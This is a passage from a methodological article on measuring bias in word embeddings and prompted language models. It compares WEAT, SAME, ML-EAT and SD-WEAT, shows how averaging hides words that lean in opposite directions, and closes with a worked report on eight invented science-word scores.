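That is the largest standard deviation fifty numbers between −1 and 1 can have, and it requires about half the runs to score +1 and half −1. So in almost every run, the model gave all the pleasant words to one name and all the unpleasant words to the other. The Asian name got the pleasant words about as often as the European one. The supporting information includes one such answer, again without naming the model, in which "kim" received all four pleasant words and "fraser" all four unpleasant ones.

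This is the same situation as in list L3, but with runs instead of words. Each run may have used a different pair of names, so the direction could depend on the names, the order of the words or chance. Plotting the 50 scores for each pair of names would help separate these possible causes.

A similar calculation works for *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which applied the test to medical topics. It reports a mean score of 0.38 over 12,000 results, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and describes this as strong stereotypical association. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so squaring a score never increases its magnitude. The average magnitude is therefore at least the mean square, which is 0.38² + 0.71² = 0.65. The average magnitude exceeds the mean by twice the negative scores' contribution to it, so that contribution is at least (0.65 − 0.38)/2 = 0.13. Since no score is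 below −1, at least 13% of the results went against the stereotype.

### New words and new instructions

To check their word lists, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a synonym for each word and repeated the tests. GPT-4's own scores changed as follows:

| Test | Original words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.762 | 0.174 |
| Science and humanities | 0.683 | 0.369 |
| Weapons and harmless objects | 0.664 | 0.897 |
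| Power | 0.155 | 0.563 |
| Mean of all 21 tests | 0.390 | 0.365 |

The overall mean hardly moved because some scores rose while others fell, so it is a poor measure of robustness to word choice. The career score shrank by more than three quarters. Some synonyms are unusual, which may matter. The published word pool includes "nuptials" and "kinfolk", probably as replacements for "wedding" and "relatives".

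Rewording the instruction changed the career score less, to 0.919 and 0.897, but had a much larger effect on the score for Arab and Muslim names. GPT-4 scored exactly −1 in every run with the original instruction, and averaged 0.214 and 0.116 with the two reworded versions. The identical −1 scores are odd enough that they could be a data error.

The best argument for the test is that its scores predict the model's decisions. When GPT-4 did the word task and then made a related decision, such as who should lead a workshop on management, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high with a score of 1 as with a score of 0, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But both tasks were in the same prompt, so the model's answer to the first could have influenced its answer to the second.

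Bai and colleagues also calculated embedding bias for the same prompts with text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The scores had a correlation of 0.36 with GPT-4's answers across individual prompts, and 0.72 after averaging by category. The results of the two methods match fairly well on which stereotypes are strong, but much less on particular prompts. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models rather than between the methods.

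### Later versions of the test

Later studies have kept the averaging. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) gives 2/5 + 3/5 − 1 = 0 as an example of a neutral result. That label is reasonable for a single answer. But if the model assigned each word the same way in every run, it would have firm associations in both directions and still score 0.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) uses 15 positive and 15 negative words per test and picks one of three instructions at random each time, to filter out noise from the phrasing. This stops a single instruction from deciding the result, but the average alone doesn't show whether the three instructions agreed.

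Refusals also complicate the results. Bai and colleagues leave a blank in their tables where a model refused to respond, so the averages for different models don't always cover the same tests. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) argue in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* that earlier tests mix refusals up with performance on the task. Their method separately models whether the system gives a valid answer and how it classifies the words.

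Word-by-word results are harder to find. Bai and colleagues print them only as examples, but their data and code are online. Counting how often GPT-4 paired each word with each label would show whether "biology" is a stable exception or was just paired with "girl" once.

### What has been shown and what is inferred

| Problem | Sentence encoders | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| A zero score can hide bias | Proved, since the formula is WEAT's | Follows from the formula, and Bai and colleagues' intervals imply a real case |
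| Words on one list point in opposite directions | Likely, but list scores alone can't show it | Shown in single answers, with no published rate |
| Different words change the result | Shown by Husse and Spitz | Shown by Bai and colleagues |
| Capitals or plurals reverse a word's direction | Inferred from static embeddings | Inferred from static embeddings |
| Word frequency reverses a word's direction | Inferred from static embeddings | Inferred from static embeddings |

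Schröder and colleagues found in their DistilBERT comparison that an effect size can rank two sets of words in the wrong order in a contextual model too.

Capitalisation may matter less or more in a contextual model than in word2vec. Unlike word2vec, a contextual model can use the rest of the sentence to give "nurse" and "Nurse" similar vectors. But if the tokeniser breaks up one of the spellings, the two may start from very different pieces. We therefore can't use kappas from the Google News embedding to predict how many words would change direction in BERT or in a current chat model. Anyone who can prompt a model could measure this by capitalising the list and rerunning the test.

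Capitalization can also cause scoring errors. Bai and colleagues' printed prompts have names in lower case, and in one printed answer the model kept "jesus" but changed "abraham" to "Abraham". A script that searched for the exact string "abraham" would miss every word the model assigned to Abraham.

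## Which ways of measuring and reporting keep opposing words visible?

Averaging the absolute values of word scores keeps opposing words from canceling out. Direct Bias does this, but compares words with a principal component that may not separate men from women. *The SAME score* also averages absolute values, but instead takes its gender direction from the average difference between the two attribute sets.

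### SAME: magnitude without direction

SAME is short for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let *ā* and *b̄* be the average vectors of the two attribute sets. The score of one word is:

$$b(w)=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert}=\cos(w,\bar a-\bar b)$$

The top line is the ordinary word-level score, so every word keeps its direction. The bottom line is the distance between the two average vectors. A word-level score of 0.04 becomes 0.10 in a model where that distance is 0.4, and 0.05 in a model where it is 0.8. After this division, the scores in every model have the same limits, −1 and 1. For a list T, SAME is the average magnitude:

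$$\text{SAME}(T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}|b(t)|$$

In the two-dimensional example where Direct Bias gave the wrong scores, the average female word lies to the left and the average male word to the right, so SAME correctly gives 1 to the fully male word and 0 to the word midway between the genders. A SAME score of zero means that every word on the list is equally similar to both groups, so SAME meets the condition that WEAT's effect size violates.

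Even when a score has the same limits in every model, its ordinary values aren't comparable between models. In a space with *k* dimensions, a randomly oriented word has an average score magnitude of about √(2/(π*k*)), which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions and 0.029 for BERT's 768. Real words aren't randomly oriented, but Mirzaev and colleagues found that Direct Bias also shrinks as dimensions increase. Adding more words doesn't fix this, because random errors can't cancel once their signs are removed. A SAME score of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a control list from the same embedding.

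SAME also works for three or more groups. The researcher picks one group as the default and takes the direction from it to each of the others. If two directions overlap, the shared part counts only toward the earlier one. Each word then has one signed component per direction, and its overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared components. Words with components of (+0.06, −0.08) and (−0.06, +0.08) both score 0.10. The overall score doesn't depend on which group is the default, but the components do, so a report that includes them has to name the default group and the order of the directions.

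### Adding a signed mean and a standard deviation

An average magnitude can't show whether the words point in the same direction. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the SAME paper, therefore added two scores. "Skew" is the signed mean, and "stereotype" is the spread of the scores around it. The printed formula for the spread misplaces the division by the number of words, so the ordinary standard deviation is the one to use.

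Together the three numbers distinguish the invented lists L1, L2 and L3 (treating their scores as already divided by the distance between the attribute sets):

| List | SAME | Signed mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: four words at +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| L2: two at +0.04, two at −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| L3: two at +0.10, two at −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Neither companion score, the signed mean or the standard deviation, is trustworthy alone, though the draft's summary describes both that way. Every word on L1 and L3 leans in one direction or the other, yet the standard deviation is 0 for L1 and the signed mean is 0 for L3.

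Even all three numbers together don't show how many words oppose the rest:

| Word-level scores | SAME | Signed mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01, +0.05, +0.06, −0.06 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| +0.04, +0.08, −0.03, −0.03 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

One word on the first list leans female, as do two on the second. The three numbers give the total weight of the opposing words, which is 0.06 for each list, but they don't show which words those are or how the weight is divided among them.

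### Testing the measures on models with known bias

Bias measures are hard to rank because nobody knows how biased an ordinary embedding is. Schröder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 330 BERT models to have known gender leanings for 258 occupations, then checked how well each measure recovered those leanings. MAC, which averages distances without contrasting the groups, did worst. The researchers also report that the separate scores for skew and stereotype had advantages over a single general score.

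They then recalculated each measure on half of the list. WEAT's effect size changed by 0.0397 of its range, at least 18 times as much as the other measures, which changed by only 0.0010 to 0.0022. If the range is the full span from −2 to 2, WEAT's effect size changed by about 0.16.

These changes are small, but half of this list is still 129 words. Among lists with equally varied scores, dropping half the words at random typically shifts the signed mean by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the full list. The mean of an eight-word list would typically shift √(258/8) ≈ 5.7 times as far.

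MAC was the most stable measure in the half-list test and also the worst at tracking bias. Both can be true because MAC doesn't change when a word moves closer to the male words and further from the female words by the same amount. Stability alone doesn't make a measure useful, since one that gave every list a score of 0.5 would be perfectly stable.

The experiment covers only occupations and one type of model, and the researchers who ran it had designed one of the measures. The 2024 revision of *The SAME score* uses practical tasks instead, such as predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Schröder and colleagues expected limited correlations between the scores and bias in these tasks, since the data for each task can add its own bias. They report that SAME outperformed similar scores and was substantially related to bias in the tasks.

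### ML-EAT: one result for each list

SAME and its companions describe a single list. When a test compares two lists, the reader also needs to know which way each of them leans. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, split the WEAT result into three levels for this purpose. The name stands for Multilevel Embedding Association Test. Their clearest example is the GloVe test that compares young and old people's names on pleasantness:

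| Level | What it gives | Young names | Old names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual WEAT effect size, for both lists together | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | An effect size for each list | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Average cosine with pleasant words | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Average cosine with unpleasant words | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists of names are associated more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and the association is stronger for the young names. A reader who saw only the 1.21 might wrongly conclude that old people's names are unpleasant.

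Level 2 starts with the average similarity of each attribute word *x* to the whole target list T, written *u*(T, *x*). It then compares the two attribute sets:

$$d_T=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}u(T,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}u(T,b)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x\in A\cup B}\,u(T,x)}$$

The significance test for this level shuffles the attribute words instead of the target words. Each list can lean significantly towards A, significantly towards B, or towards neither, so two lists have nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues call a pattern "divergent" if the lists lean opposite ways (two patterns), "uniform" if they lean the same way (two), "singular" if only one list leans (four) and "non-directional" if neither does (one). The young and old names show a uniform pattern.

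Only two of the ten original WEAT tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, were divergent in GloVe, meaning that their two word lists leaned in opposite directions. People usually describe WEAT results in general this way, for example by saying that science is male and the arts are female. In the science test, science leaned male (0.83) but the arts leaned neither way (−0.05). In the maths test, neither list leaned significantly (0.38 for maths and −0.33 for arts).

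A list with "no significant lean" may still lean. With eight attribute words on each side and roughly normal values, a list needs a Level 2 effect size of about 0.82 to reach significance, so a moderate lean would fall short. The science list only just reached significance.

Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on embeddings of books from each decade. The usual effect size rose from 0.07 in the 1960s to 1.25 in the 1990s. At the second level, however, neither list leaned significantly in either decade, and the 1990s values were only 0.38 for maths and −0.18 for arts. The change in gender bias was therefore less dramatic than the usual effect size suggests, though these results can't show that nothing changed.

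Reporting results separately for each list also helps when the main effect size changes sign. In one test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the effect size for photographs of white and Black people was 1.05, which seems to favour white people. When Wolfe and colleagues put the attribute words into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", it became −1.20. Both groups of images leaned towards unpleasant words each time, and the sign changed because a different group leaned further towards them.

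The third level can show when cosine similarity is a poor measure for an embedding. In the smallest GPT-2 model, every average cosine was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. One of the tests still had an effect size of −1.20.

### What ML-EAT still averages away

None of the three levels shows the individual target words. The numerator of the Level 2 formula equals the list's signed mean, because it averages the same cosines in a different order. Opposing words on a list therefore cancel before the test begins. The standard deviation in the denominator doesn't reveal this, because it measures variation across the attribute words.

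Level 3 adds a standard deviation for each set of cosines, but this can also miss the problem. Take two invented lists of two words each:

| List | Cosine with male words | Cosine with female words | Word-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, word 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| P, word 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Q, word 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Q, word 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Lists P and Q have the same average cosine with each gender, 0.10, and the same spread, even though both words on P lean strongly and both words on Q are neutral.

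The remedy is to run Level 2 on one word at a time, which makes it the single-category test that Caliskan and colleagues used for occupations. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo applied this test to embeddings from OpenAI and Google in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, so it also works with newer models.

The sign of the single-category score gives the word's direction. Its size shows how consistent the target word's association is across the attribute words. Like WEAT's effect size, it can reach 2 even when the word leans only slightly toward one attribute set, so a report also needs the plain word-level score.

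### Redrawing the attribute words

*Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) introduces SD-WEAT, a measure meant to depend less on one fixed choice of attribute words. SD-WEAT pools the two attribute sets, draws two new sets of two words each at random, and calculates an effect size. It repeats this 100 times and reports the standard deviation of the results.

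SD-WEAT gives more consistent results than WEAT. Two of the original tests use the same European American and African American names but different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Their WEAT effect sizes are 1.50 and 1.28, and their SD-WEAT scores are 0.96 and 0.98. SD-WEAT also varied less when Gray and colleagues retrained the embeddings.

SD-WEAT handles opposing words worse than WEAT does, though. It doesn't show the direction of a bias, because a random draw is as likely to put the male words in the first set as in the second. Each of its 100 effect sizes also averages over the target words, so opposing words cancel out in each one, as they do in WEAT's single effect size.

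Random draws also weaken the contrast. With eight male and eight female words in the pool, only 14% of draws put two male words against two female words, and in 36% the two sets have the same mix of genders. For maths against arts in GloVe, the SD-WEAT score was 0.69, but attribute words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave larger scores (p > 0.99). The weakened contrast may explain this odd result. Another possible reason is that the maths and arts lists differ in so many ways that almost any contrast separates them.

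### When zero is not neutral

Word-by-word scores keep opposing words visible only if a score of zero is a sensible dividing line. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested this for race in three embeddings, trained on Google News, South African news, and a mixture of Wikipedia and news called Wiki-News. The scale ran from African to European first names, taken from *Anchoring race* (2026), which had compared name-based scales with human ratings. *Whose Centre Holds?* then placed on the scale 180 everyday words that should have no racial association, such as words for tools and places.

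If zero were neutral, about half of these words would fall on each side. In Wiki-News, at least 99% of them were on the white side. Their average position on the scale that pooled all the names was −0.31, compared with −0.04 in the other two embeddings.

A report that prints every score can still hide opposing words if everyday words don't average zero. On the Wiki-News scale, the average everyday word scores −0.31. Words at −0.20 and −0.40 have the same sign, but relative to that average, the first leans towards the African names by 0.11 and the second leans towards the European names by 0.09. Subtracting the average score of a control list of everyday words would show that they point in opposite directions.

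Five people rated how neutral each candidate control word was, and their individual ratings agreed no better than chance, so the researchers kept only words with a low average rating. Control words should also be about as common as the target words, because when the researchers used rarer words in the Google News embedding, the average moved slightly to the Black side for most of the name lists.

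The researchers also found that one end of a scale can dominate the result, which they call "overshoot". They measured each word's similarity to the African names alone and to the European names alone, and checked how well each predicted the word's position on the combined scale. In Google News, similarity to the African names was the much better predictor, while in South African news it was similarity to the European names. Both results held in all 1,000 repetitions with random subsets of the names. In Wiki-News, the African names dominated in only 59% of repetitions.

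In 87% of the comparisons, the dominant end was the one whose similarities varied more from word to word. Correctly subtracting one set of similarities from the other can produce this. Suppose the similarities to African names have a standard deviation of 0.08, those to European names have one of 0.04, and the two correlate at 0.5. The difference between them then correlates at 0.87 with the African similarities and 0 with the European ones, so nearly all its information comes from the African side.

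*Whose Centre Holds?* treats overshoot as a distortion that overstates one end of the scale. It could also be an accurate result, if the text associates words with one group more variably than with the other. Either way, a reader can't detect it from the difference alone. Printing both similarities next to each score would show whether "leans white" means close to the European names or only far from the African ones.

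### A worked report for eight words

Suppose a researcher expects science words to lean male and scores eight of them in a case-sensitive embedding, using eight male and eight female attribute words. Positive scores indicate a male lean. A control list of everyday words that are as common as the science words averages zero, so the scores need no adjustment. All the figures are invented.

| Word as listed | Score | Signed mean without this word | Score with first letter capitalised | Score in all capitals |
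|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | +0.10 | +0.009 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| physics | +0.06 | +0.014 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| astronomy | +0.04 | +0.017 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| geology | +0.03 | +0.019 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| experiment | +0.01 | +0.021 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| laboratory | −0.01 | +0.024 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| chemistry | −0.02 | +0.026 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| biology | −0.05 | +0.030 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The results for the whole list go in a second table. In the all-lower-case version, only "einstein" differs from the original list, with a score of +0.03. The last column gives the lowest and highest signed means when one word is left out at a time.

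| Version of the list | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Opposing words | Signed mean with one word left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | +0.020 | 0.040 | 3 of 8 | +0.009 to +0.030 |
| All lower case | +0.011 | 0.031 | 3 of 8 | +0.004 to +0.020 |
| First letter capitalised | +0.008 | 0.038 | 4 of 8 | −0.006 to +0.014 |
| All capitals | −0.005 | 0.023 | 4 of 8 | −0.009 to 0 |

Given only the signed mean of +0.020, the researcher would probably have reported that science leans male. The tables show that three of the eight words lean female and that the signed mean is half the mean magnitude. The list keeps its male lean whichever word is left out, but more than half of that lean depends on "Einstein", a man's name. When the words are capitalised, leaving out "Einstein" reverses the list's direction. In all capitals, the full list leans slightly female.

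Some individual words give more consistent results. "Physics", "geology" and "Einstein" lean male in every version, and "chemistry" and "biology" lean female. "Astronomy", "experiment" and "laboratory" change direction with their spelling, so the researcher shouldn't assign them a direction. The researcher could fairly report that this embedding associates physics with men and biology with women, and that the list as a whole has no dependable lean.

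Counting opposing words gives "laboratory", at −0.01, the same weight as "biology", at −0.05. A researcher who decides beforehand that scores less than 0.02 from zero are negligible would report two opposing words instead of three. An interval for each word, like those from the hierarchical model, would show which small scores could be either positive or negative.

The researcher should also state which embedding and attribute words produced the scores, and how many words the software found in each version. Lower-casing the text before training would reduce the second table to one row but also merge names with ordinary words. Repeating both tables with a different set of gender words would test the effect of that choice, which matters at least as much as capitalisation.

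A table of every word is unwieldy for a list as long as the 258 occupations. A plot of all the scores in order, with a line at zero and another at the control average, shows the opposing words just as well, and the individual scores can go in a data file.
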